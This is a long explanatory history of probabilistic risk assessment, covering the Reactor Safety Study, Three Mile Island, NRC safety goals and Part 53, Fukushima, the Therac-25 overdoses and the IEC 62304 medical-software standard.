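The AEC wanted the study largely to reassure the public. Critics of nuclear power kept citing WASH-740, and the AEC's general manager hoped the new report would "bury" it. But Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" In May 1973 Norman Rasmussen, the MIT professor who directed the study, gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for the chance of a core-melt accident with serious health consequences. They approved the full project, though his team had done little fault-tree work by then.

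The study took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. It examined two plants, a pressurised water reactor at Surry in Virginia and a boiling water reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, and the final report of October 1975 put it at one in 20,000. At the final rate, the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980 would together have a one in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. According to Wellock, the draft figure ended regulators' faith in "one in a million". Apostolakis says core damage was previously believed to have a frequency of 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year, which would make the final estimate 5,000 times higher.

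The predicted consequences were milder than many people had feared. Most melted cores at Surry would sink through the concrete floor into the ground, where the soil would trap much of the radioactivity. The study put the chance of an accident that killed ten or more people within a year at about one in three million per reactor-year. Rasmussen's rough estimate of deaths had therefore not been far off, but it was a surprise how often a core might melt, and why.

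| What starts the accident at Surry | How often it happens, per reactor-year | Core melts it causes, per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Small leak (hole of ½ to 2 inches) | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Medium leak (2 to 6 inches) | 3 in 10,000 | 6 |
| Large break (over 6 inches) | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Loss of outside power | 1 in 5 | 6 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

Designers had prepared most carefully for the large break, but small leaks were estimated to cause about seven times as many meltdowns. The leaks were expected to be ten times as common, and the equipment for dealing with them was not much more reliable. A large break lowers the pressure enough for low-pressure pumps to flood the core, but a small leak leaves it high, so the plant depends on separate high-pressure pumps.

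Partway through an accident, an operator had to realign the emergency cooling system by hand, and mistakes at this step accounted for much of the chance that the system would fail.

Some of the worst potential releases at Surry involved two valves in series between the high-pressure reactor water and low-pressure pipes that led outside the containment building. If one valve failed open, nobody would notice, and if the other then ruptured, the reactor would leak through those pipes and bypass the containment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculated that testing each valve monthly would make this accident about 20 times less likely. A designer who considered only pipe breaks inside the containment would have had no reason to ask for that test.

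At Peach Bottom, leaks contributed little to the risk. Most of it came from ordinary shutdowns, about ten a year, followed by a failure to remove the heat or to stop the reaction. The study estimated that the shutdown system had about a 4 in 100,000 chance of failing at Surry and about a one in a million chance at Peach Bottom. Both figures are far below Epler's, but the one for Peach Bottom, a GE reactor, is still about 500 million times the figure GE had defended.

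### The Lewis review

The executive summary made the results look much more certain than they were. It listed a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident, one in 5 billion, beside the chances of dying in a car crash or from lightning, and said that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. The road figures came from counted deaths, but the reactor figures came from a long chain of estimates, including many component failure rates that were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. The comparison also left out delayed deaths from cancer. For an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor-year, the same study predicted about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades.

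The team could not be sure that it had found every important sequence, either. It had judged large electrical fires to be a minor risk. Then, in March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected 628 safety-related cables. The analysts calculated that similar fires might cause about one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the total from all other causes, and concluded that this was within the study's margin of error.

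*Reactor safety study (wash-1400)* (1976), a review of the final report, identified several significant areas that were deficient or contained unjustified assumptions. In 1977, after hearings in Congress, the NRC appointed seven experts to examine the study. Their chairman was Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

The Lewis group, which reported in September 1978, found that event trees and fault trees were sound methods and wanted the NRC to use them more. But it could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and was "certain that the error bands are understated". It doubted the weather model, thought the evacuation assumptions were too optimistic, and found that the study had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The study had considered only plants running at full power, and the group called the study's report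 "inscrutable".

On 18 January 1979 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study and said they did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. They did not reject the method, but the official Tom Murley recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff", according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Wellock.

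The commissioners had good reason to distrust the total. A PRA can still help compare causes when its total is unreliable, because some errors, such as a poor estimate for a pump that appears in every sequence, affect all the causes alike. But even the comparisons needed care, because the study's estimates for meltdowns from small leaks and from large breaks differed only sevenfold, while its own error factors for those estimates were about 3 and about 10, respectively.

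### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, pumps failed in the secondary cooling system of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for hours, while the operators misread the situation and turned off pumps that the core needed. Part of the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactivity, and people nearby received no significant dose.

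The accident was a small leak made worse by human error. WASH-1400 had singled out that combination when most safety work still concentrated on large breaks, though it had not predicted the exact sequence. Bartel notes that the reactor it analyzed at Surry came from a different manufacturer, and that the analysts had not considered operators turning off the pumps because they misread an instrument. But someone who had taken the study seriously would have looked harder at small leaks and at what operators could see on their panels.

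Three Mile Island did less to settle the disputed estimate of meltdown risk. US plants had completed 200 reactor-years by 1975, when about 50 were operating, so they had probably run for roughly 400 by the time of the accident. At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%. At the study's upper bound, which Apostolakis gives as 3 in 10,000, it was about 11%. A single accident can't show that the estimate was too low, but it gave the commissioners no reason to take back what they had said about it in January.

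The accident changed the NRC staff's view of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The official inquiries called for more use of PRA, and it gradually returned to the agency's work. The design basis accidents stayed in the rules, so the NRC now had two ways of judging whether a plant was safe, and they would not always give the same result.

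## Acceptable risk: how nuclear regulators set probability beside the older rules

In January 1979 the NRC's commissioners declared the best available estimate of reactor risk unreliable. Less than four months later their Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, urged them to set numerical safety goals. The committee accepted that risk estimates were uncertain and that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. It wanted the goals to serve as yardsticks for that judgement. The NRC presumed that a plant was safe enough if it complied with the older rules, but nobody had stated how much risk remained at a plant that did.

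In 1980 the committee proposed a first set of goals, which gave extra weight to accidents that would kill many people at once. The NRC adopted its own version in 1983 for a two-year trial and barred its staff from using it to license plants. During the trial, the staff compared the goals with a few decisions they had already made. The decisions were generally consistent with the goals, although the result depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty.

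### The 1986 safety goals

The final policy of August 1986 sets two qualitative goals. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals. Its risk to society should be comparable to or less than the risk from competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

The Commission then chose 0.1% as low enough to count as no significant addition to risk. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

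Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 translates these limits into 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The first figure implies that if 10,000 people lived within a mile of a plant, about five of them would die in ordinary accidents each year. A plant at the limit would add an average of one prompt death every 200 years.

The Commission thought that people living near a plant would have no special concern about a risk this low. It did not say that any higher risk would be significant, so a plant above the limit is not necessarily unsafe. Both limits protect individuals and stay the same however many people are exposed.

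### Why core damage stands in for deaths

To compare a plant with these limits directly, an analyst has to trace each accident from the first equipment failure to the radiation exposure of people nearby. The result depends on the wind, the evacuation and the health effects of radiation as well as on the plant. Engineers therefore usually work with *core damage frequency*, the expected number of times per reactor-year that a loss of cooling will severely damage the fuel.

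The link between core damage and prompt deaths is a chain of three factors:

risk to a neighbour = core damage frequency × chance of a large early release × chance that the release kills that neighbour

An early release is one that escapes before people nearby can leave. The NRC's benchmark for core damage frequency is 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and a common benchmark for the chance that the containment then fails is 0.1. Together they allow one large early release in 100,000 reactor-years. The plant then stays within the limit for prompt deaths if the third factor is no higher than:

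5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ (10⁻⁴ × 0.1) = 0.05

The stand-in therefore works if a large early release would kill, on average, no more than one in 20 of the people within a mile. This is plausible partly because the wind carries most of a release in one direction. Using existing plant studies, the NRC staff judged that one such release in 100,000 reactor-years would meet the limit. The corresponding condition for cancer is that core damage causes fatal cancer in no more than 2% of people within ten miles, since 10⁻⁴ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The staff considered the limit on prompt deaths the stricter of the two.

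The benchmark of 10⁻⁴ appeared in the 1983 trial, but the Commission left it out of the 1986 policy. That policy proposed that large releases should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff spent years trying to define "large", then concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health limits. The Commission let them stop, and core damage frequency and large early release frequency replaced the guideline in practice. The staff later tried to add both measures to the policy, but the Commission declined in 2001, and the 1986 text is still in effect.

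### Plant examinations and the 1995 policy

The safety goals were meant for judging the regulations as a whole, so they did not show where a particular plant was weak. In November 1988 the NRC asked every operator to examine its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, estimate the probabilities of core damage and release, and reduce them where necessary. The NRC did not require probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), but by 1995 most operators had used it, though the quality of their assessments varied.

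That year the Commission adopted a policy on PRA. According to the NRC, the policy called for wider use of PRA "in a manner that complements the NRC's deterministic approach" and supports defence in depth. The Commission also wanted to use PRA to remove unnecessary conservatism from its rules. Operators still had to obey each rule until the NRC changed it.

### Deciding on a change to a plant

Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC drafted in 1997, turned this policy into a procedure for operators who want to change something the NRC relied on when it licensed the plant. For example, an operator whose licence allows three days to repair one of a plant's two emergency diesel generators before the reactor must shut down might ask for 14 days.

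The plant's core damage frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year. With one generator out of service, it would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ if the plant ran that way all year. If one generator needs a long repair each year and the work uses all 11 extra days, the increase is:

(2 × 10⁻⁴ − 5 × 10⁻⁵) × 11/365 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year

The guide sorts such increases into three bands.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Plant's total core damage frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
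|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Usually any level | Will consider it; the increase is "very small" |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Must be below 10⁻⁴ | Will consider it; the increase is "small" |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Any level | Will not normally consider it |

The request falls in the middle band, and the new total of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ is below 10⁻⁴, so it passes. The operator must also check large early releases, for which every figure in the table is ten times lower. If a tenth of the added core damage accidents led to such a release, the increase would be 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is also in the middle band.

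The result depends heavily on the inputs. If both generators needed a long repair every year, the increase would be about 9 × 10⁻⁶, just inside the band. If the analysts had underestimated the added risk by a factor of three, even one repair a year would put the request over the limit. Errors of that size are common in PRA, so reviewers have to check the calculation as well as which band the result falls in.

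Even a request in the lowest band can fail, because the guide has four other conditions. The change must comply with existing rules unless the operator is also seeking an exemption or a rule change. It must also preserve defence in depth and adequate safety margins, and the operator must monitor its effects.

These conditions make the procedure *risk-informed*. In a *risk-based* procedure, the calculated risk alone would determine the decision. A reactor with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year and no containment building would average one large early release per million reactor-years even if every damaged core caused one, which is a tenth of the rate the benchmark allows. A risk-based regulator could approve this design, but a risk-informed one would ask what protects the public if the 10⁻⁶ is wrong. General Electric had proposed a milder version of this trade in the 1960s,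 when it wanted to rely on better cooling instead of stronger containment.

Risk-informed regulation treats requests to relax a rule somewhat differently from proposals to tighten one. An operator can ask for a change that raises core damage frequency by up to 10⁻⁵. When the NRC wants to impose an improvement beyond what adequate protection requires, it must show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. Under its guidelines, a reduction in core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ or more is clearly substantial, but a plant that starts at 5 × 10⁻⁵ cannot achieve that. Smaller reductions can qualify, but they are harder to justify.

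### Fukushima

A PRA adds up the risks of the accidents that the analysts listed, so an accident they left out contributes nothing to the total. Floods and earthquakes are especially easy to underestimate because they can disable several safety systems at once.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded generators, switchboards and batteries, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's defences were designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but it did not raise the defences.

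A simplified calculation shows how much such an event can add to the risk. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in five years, each of its two generators fails 2% of the time, and power has a 20% chance of not returning before the core is damaged. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of core damage is 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year. If a tsunami that disables everything arrives once in 1,000 years, it adds 10⁻³ per year, about 60 times as much. Adding a third generator in the same basement would hardly change the total.

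The tsunami's frequency is also the number engineers know least about. They can count generator failures every year, but they can learn little from a few centuries of patchy records about a wave that may come once in a thousand years.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* had already argued that American risk studies assumed plants complied with safety requirements and had no design errors, even though violations and errors had been reported to the NRC. Under IEC 61508, many of those errors would count as systematic failures, whose rate is as hard to estimate in a reactor as in software. In comments on a later NRC rule, Romney Duffey argued that PRA could not include every scenario or be validated by direct comparison with data.

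The accident record supports some of this criticism, but less decisively than it first appears. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, about 1.5 core melts would be expected in that time. There were five, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, leaving out smaller cases of melted fuel. If the five were independent, the chance of at least that many would be about 1.6%. But one tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. If they count as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of at least three is about 18%. The world's reactors also differed greatly in design, and most were outside the United States. More importantly, a frequency calculated for one reactor at a time is of little use for estimating the chance of several failing together.

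Fukushima cannot be blamed on PRA alone, because the 6-metre tsunami was a design basis assumption, the kind of fixed limit that PRA was supposed to complement. In a good PRA, analysts would have worked out what happened at 6, 10 and 15 metres, and would have found that nearly all the protection failed once water reached the electrical rooms. The owner could have acted on that finding without knowing exactly how often a wave that high would come.

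The regulator also defends PRA by comparing it with the alternative. The advisory committee conceded in 1987 that no risk analysis could be complete, but said that the NRC and industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with PRA than without it. The NRC's main response to Fukushima was a 2012 order that US plants prepare for the loss of all alternating-current power at every reactor on a site at once, with portable equipment to keep the fuel cool. The order applied defence in depth because the calculations might be wrong, and did not depend on an estimate of how often such a loss would occur.

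Fukushima also exposed a gap in the safety goals. Radiation caused no prompt deaths among the public, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The 1986 limits cover only deaths, so a plant could meet them even if an accident there could make a region uninhabitable. NRC staff had pointed out in 1997, citing Chernobyl, that there was no goal for contaminated land. After Fukushima, most of the advisory committee wanted the NRC to explore changing its treatment of economic damage. The Commission chose only to update its cost-benefit guidance, and said that economic harm should not have the same regulatory standing as public health and safety.

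### Reactors without a core to damage

Core damage frequency applies only to reactors whose core can be damaged. In some molten salt reactors the fuel is liquid in normal operation, and the NRC (2026) acknowledges in its replies to public comments that "core damage" may have no useful meaning for these reactors. Many of the older rules also assume that ordinary water cools the reactor, so designers who used another coolant had to seek exemptions.

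In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would work for any type of reactor. The NRC published the resulting rule, 10 CFR Part 53, on 30 March 2026 as *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), and it took effect on 29 April. Applicants can use Part 53 or either of the two older routes, Parts 50 and 52 (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

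Every plant licensed under Part 53 must have a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), another "systematic risk evaluation", or a combination of the two, according to eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*. The applicant must use it alongside other accepted engineering methods to identify potential failures, vulnerabilities to internal and external hazards, and other potential contributors to an accident. The analysis must cover every operating state, including shutdown, and the operator must update it at least every five years.

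The analysis must also help show that the plant meets the safety criteria. Under eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, these include having the equipment, staff and programmes to deal with accidents outside the design basis. Applicants also propose their own overall measures of risk and targets for them, which need the NRC's approval. The 1986 health limits are one acceptable choice. An industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 adds a graph of accident frequency against radiation dose, much like the one Farmer proposed in 1967. The NRC warns that the line on this graph is not a legal limit.

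Part 53 keeps several older concepts. Applicants must still analyse design basis accidents by largely deterministic methods, and they may not rely on one engineered feature, human action or programme alone to handle the full range of other accidents. Some companies wanted to base a licence on a single worst-case accident, as regulators had once done with the "maximum credible accident". The NRC refused, because one accident was not enough to determine what staff, equipment and programmes a whole plant needed.

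The NRC removed or narrowed several requirements between the proposal of October 2024 and the final rule.

| In the proposal | In the final rule | The NRC's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A PRA for every plant | A PRA, another systematic risk evaluation or both | Applicants needed more flexibility |
| Design to limit releases if a large airliner hits the plant | Dropped | Such attacks are now less likely, and other analyses cover similar damage |
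| A programme to keep public doses from routine discharges "as low as is reasonably achievable" | A programme to control and monitor discharges, without that phrase | The general radiation rules are sufficient |
| NRC-approved technical codes for all safety-significant equipment | Required only for the equipment that handles design basis accidents | Reviewing so many codes would slow licensing |
| A separate section on accepting stricter criteria in return for more freedom in operation | Dropped | Applicants can do this under the main safety criteria |

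The airliner requirement is the hardest of these to replace with a risk analysis, because nobody can estimate how often someone will attack a plant. In 1980, the advisory committee had named sabotage as one reason very low accident frequencies were hard to demonstrate. The NRC argued that the main benefit of the existing airliner rule was better knowledge of the plant, which Part 53 applicants would largely gain from their other analyses. It therefore concluded that a separate study would not be worth its cost.

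Supporters expect the new route to be faster. NRC chairman Ho Nieh called it "a historic milestone", according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), and an NRC press release (2026) says developers will no longer need exemptions from rules written for water-cooled reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by perhaps half. These forecasts depend heavily on the risk analysis. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes probabilistic risk assessment as largely complementary under the older routes but central under Part 53, where it affects how applicants classify equipment and plan for emergencies and security. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* warns that applicants who start this work late could lose the time they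 hoped to save.

Allowing applicants to propose their own measure of risk drew objections. One commenter said that the NRC had taken years to develop such measures and that expecting an applicant to do so in a single application was unrealistic. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the requirement subjective and said it would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. The NRC replied that applicants could use the existing health limits and that it would issue more guidance. That should reassure applicants who want a familiar target, but it only partly answers the Union's objection, because others can still propose new measures.

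New York State objected that applicants had to submit only a summary of their probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), so the public could not check the full analysis. The NRC answered that a description was enough, because Part 52 had once required applicants to submit so much PRA material that the requirement proved impractical. The NRC expects to review more detail about risk under Part 53 than it usually did under Part 52, and to publish the information supporting its decision unless that information is protected.

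## Software failure in medical devices: a probability fixed at one

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), also designed nuclear reactors. In March 1983, AECL had analysed the machine with a fault tree, the method reactor analysts use to trace a system's failure back to its parts. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) explain why the analysis missed the danger.

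### Software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or, for deeper tumours, with X-rays. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, could do the same, but its computer only added convenience. Its separate circuits monitored the electron beam, and its mechanical interlocks kept the machine from operating unsafely. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and decided not to duplicate all of the Therac-20's hardware protection.

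One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from code for an older machine, and left very little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested it for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if the software never failed in that time, 2,700 hours of use would show only that its failure rate was below about one in 590 hours, at 99% confidence, by the formula for failure-free testing.

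AECL's analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. They counted only faulty computer components and random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. They left out any remaining programming errors, noting that testing had reduced these and that software does not wear out. In the terms IEC 61508 later introduced, they estimated random hardware failures and treated systematic failures as if they could not happen.

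The older Therac-20 had related software errors, but it also had the hardware interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked. Those interlocks prevented any injuries, so nobody recognised the errors until after the Therac-25 accidents.

AECL was slow to suspect the software. When a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, reported an overdose in July 1985, the company blamed a switch. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. The software problem was found only after two overdoses that spring in Tyler, Texas. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986 and asked AECL for a plan to correct it. AECL revised the plan five times, and the machine at Yakima overdosed another patient before the last revision. In February 1987 the FDA told AECL to advise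 customers to stop using the machine for routine treatment.

The corrections included a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength. AECL also repeated its safety analysis, this time giving every kind of software error the same failure rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, compares this to assigning one rate to every type of failure in a car. Hiring a consultant to inspect the code was more useful. The inspection could not provide high confidence in the functions that spread the beam and selected its energy, so AECL fitted both with interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

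### From computers in machines to software alone

In 1996 the FDA extended its quality rules from manufacturing to design and required makers to validate their software. The same year, the IEC published IEC 60601-1-4, which told makers of electrical medical equipment containing computers to manage risks and follow a development lifecycle, much as drafts of IEC 61508 proposed for industry. The IEC later merged IEC 60601-1-4 into the general standard for medical electrical equipment, according to Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013). Team-NB is an association of the organisations that assess medical devices for the European market.

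Those rules treated software as part of a machine, but hospitals were also buying programs that ran on ordinary computers. In May 2006, the IEC published IEC 62304, which covers software inside a device and software that is itself a device (IEC, 2006). It sets out tasks for developing and maintaining the software and leaves final validation of the product to other standards. According to Team-NB, the EU harmonised it under all three of its medical device directives, the FDA recognised it, and China issued an identical standard.

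### The term nobody could estimate

Medical device makers judge a risk by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The IEC calls risk a "combination" of the two, and many makers score each and multiply the scores. The likelihood of harm is the probability that something goes wrong multiplied by the probability that it then injures someone.

IEC 62304 stated that there was no agreement on how to estimate the probability of software failure using traditional statistical methods. It therefore told manufacturers to assume a probability of 100% wherever a hazard could result from software not behaving as specified. This was the opposite of AECL's initial calculation, which left out software errors and so in effect gave them a probability of zero.

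The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, illustrates the effect with a program that displays the wrong drug. Suppose hospital staff fail to notice a wrong drug 10% of the time, and a patient who takes it has a 5% chance of serious harm. Under the rule, the chance of serious harm per prescription is:

1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

If the program displays the wrong drug once in 100,000 prescriptions, the true figure is 1 in 20 million. The table shows what a maker following the rule gains from different improvements.

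| What the maker does | Assumed chance of a wrong display | Chance that nobody notices | Chance of serious harm per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 200 |
| Removes nine-tenths of the program's failures | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 200 |
| Adds a scanner that catches 99% of the wrong drugs staff miss | 1 | 0.001 | 1 in 20,000 |

The scanner has to check the drug against the doctor's original order. If it takes the order from the faulty program, it will approve the wrong drug.

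The rule encourages makers to add protection outside the program, which the Therac-25 lacked. But better programming does not lower the estimated risk under this rule, and a company that makes only software may have no realistic design that passes. If a maker accepts a risk of no more than one in a million, the checks outside the program must be 5,000 times better than those in the first row.

Taken literally, the rule is also false, because any test in which the program gives the right answer disproves it. The Johner Institute suggests that makers who follow good practice and test nearly all their code should be able to assume at most one failure in 100 uses, even for new software. That would lower the probability in the example to 1 in 20,000. A maker could support the one-in-100 figure with about 460 failure-free trials, provided the trials resembled real use. Without them, the maker would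 be inferring a failure rate from development methods, which is the weak step in reasoning from safety integrity levels.

The drafters may never have intended the rule to apply to the whole risk calculation. Georg Heidenreich, who took part in the discussions, says the 100% probability was only for classifying software, not for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. The wording evidently did not make this clear, since the Johner Institute still offers manufacturers arguments to use against auditors who insist on the 100% figure.

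### Three classes of software

IEC 62304 sorts software into classes that determine how much work its developers must do. If failure is certain, the classes can differ only in the severity of the harm it could cause. In the 2006 edition, class A software could not injure anyone, class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and class C software could cause death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

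| Task | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the complete program against its requirements | Since 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| Divide the program into units and verify them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write a detailed design for each unit | No | No | Yes |

A maker could lower the class only by adding hardware protection, and only by one step, from C to B or from B to A. Team-NB told makers that training, warnings in the manual, review by a doctor and separate protective systems that contained software did not count.

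These limits made sense for a radiation machine, where an engineer can add a circuit that cuts off the beam. Team-NB's example of a software-only hazard is a program that flips an image, causing a doctor to amputate the wrong leg. No circuit can prevent that, so the program stays in class C. Its maker can still separate out the parts that cannot contribute to such harm and give them a lower class. The maker can also narrow the program's intended use, but that may mean giving up the product's purpose.

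### The 2015 amendment

In June 2015, IEC's amendment *Medical device software* (2015) changed the classification. All 30 ISO members that voted approved it. To choose the class, makers still assume that the software fails, but the amended text lets them use more realistic estimates elsewhere in the risk analysis.

The amendment also expanded the kinds of protective measures that can lower the software's class. Only measures outside the software system count, but these can now include independent software and health care procedures as well as hardware. If these measures make the risk acceptable, the software is in class A. Otherwise, it is in class B or C, depending on the severity of the injury. The amendment also removed the rule that outside measures could lower the class by only one step.

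In the wrong-drug example, the staff's checks and the scanner now count, and together they reduce the risk to 1 in 20,000. If the maker accepts serious harm up to once in 10,000 prescriptions, the program is in class A. If the maker's limit is once in 100,000, the same program is in class C and needs a detailed design for every unit. The standard leaves this limit to ISO 14971, the standard for medical device risk management, under which the maker's management decides how to set it.

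The amendment corrected an unfairness to companies that make only software, but it also relies more on people. A nurse who checks a drug may be tired or may trust the screen. After the first Therac-25 overdose, at a clinic in Georgia, the patient told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was not possible. The risk analysis has to allow for human error of this kind.

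The amendment may not have changed much in practice. Christian Kaestner, who has helped draft the standard since 2013, says in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that the new classification was meant to keep makers from always ending up in class C, and that whether it worked is debatable. The amendment also included a clause to help makers bring software older than the standard into compliance, which Kaestner says some have used "to cheat".

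### A second edition that keeps slipping

In 2013 Team-NB expected a full revision in 2015. The amendment came out that year instead, while work on a second edition continued.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | The IEC and ISO circulated a draft for a vote, and it failed |
| October to December 2019 | Members voted on a second draft |
| January to March 2021 | Members voted on a third draft |
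| Around the turn of 2021–22 | The project's status changed to "withdrawn" |
| 2025 | A new committee draft drew just under 1,500 comments |
| 2028 or 2029 | Expected publication |

The IEC forecasts publication in October 2028. In July 2026 the Johner Institute thought 2029 might be more realistic, because it did not expect a final draft before 2028. The IEC's project record, as shown on the *Health software* page of Serbia's standards body, ISS, lists 29 May 2026 for the next committee draft, but at the start of July the working group was still planning to issue a second committee draft "in the coming weeks".

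The new edition would cover "health software", which includes fitness apps and hospital record systems as well as medical devices. It would replace the three classes with two "process rigour levels". Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and level II to classes B and C. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) notes that two levels fit better with the related standard on security. The draft also adds planning requirements for products that contain AI.

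The next revision of IEC 62304 would change the assumption of certain failure again. Kaestner and Furlong explain in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304* that makers would assume a 100% probability that the software contains defects, but could assume a lower probability that these defects cause failures if they can justify it. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February certainly has a defect, but it fails on only one day in 1,461. A maker who can't quantify the probability of failure would have to assume the highest probability level. Software would qualify for level I if it was very unlikely to contribute to harm or the harm was negligible.

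The drafters are thus letting makers estimate the quantity that the 2006 edition told them not to. The maker bears the burden of proof, which is an improvement on AECL's unexplained 10⁻¹¹. But "very unlikely" needs a definition, and Kaestner and Furlong report that the team is putting much effort into an annex to explain it, along with "negligible harm" and "worst case".

### Why it has taken so long

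Kaestner says the first attempt stalled because key stakeholders could not reach consensus, but the published account leaves out what they disagreed about.

Workload explains little of the delay. Kaestner roughly estimates that three people discussing each of 1,500 comments for five minutes would use about 47 workdays in total, or about 16 each. Writing in 500 accepted changes would take one person about ten more days. Most of the experts have other jobs, but this is still weeks of work in a project that has lasted more than a decade.

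The dispute over probability is a more likely explanation, although it does not fit the early failures well. The members who voted in 2015 accepted a narrower 100% assumption, and no ISO member voted against it. The 2019 draft, IEC's *Health software*, still had a section on safety classification, and its list of significant changes includes the scope and general requirements but not the classes. Rigour levels had appeared by the third draft, IEC's *Health software* (2021). Abolishing the three classes therefore probably did not cause the 2018 draft to fail, though it may have contributed to the withdrawal and could cause problems now.

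The wider scope is the explanation that best fits the record. The IEC prepared the 2015 amendment with ISO's committee on quality management for medical devices. For the second edition, it worked with ISO's health informatics committee, which was already voting on the draft that failed in 2018. A standard for fitness apps and hospital records affects firms that have never worked under medical device law. It also can't simply require compliance with medical device standards, so the drafters have had to give up the binding reference to ISO 14971. The comparison with 2015 is imperfect because that amendment was much shorter and manufacturers needed it to meet European directives.

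Another reason is that nobody urgently needs the new edition. The Johner Institute regards the amended text as the state of the art, although the EU has not harmonised it. A country that dislikes a draft loses little by voting against it.

The current team is trying to avoid what Kaestner calls "yet another stopped project" by staying close to a short design specification from the first attempt. The specification has majority support, but not every national committee is happy with it. Members of the German committee are already discussing how manufacturers could, in effect, bring back classes B and C within level II.

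## The fixed design: approving medical software that will change

IEC 62304 covers how developers build medical software, but regulators decide whether a company may sell the finished device. They have traditionally approved one fixed design. In the United States, the maker of a device that needs review must show that the device is safe and effective or, more often, "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (the predicate). If the maker later changes the device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the FDA generally requires a new submission, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

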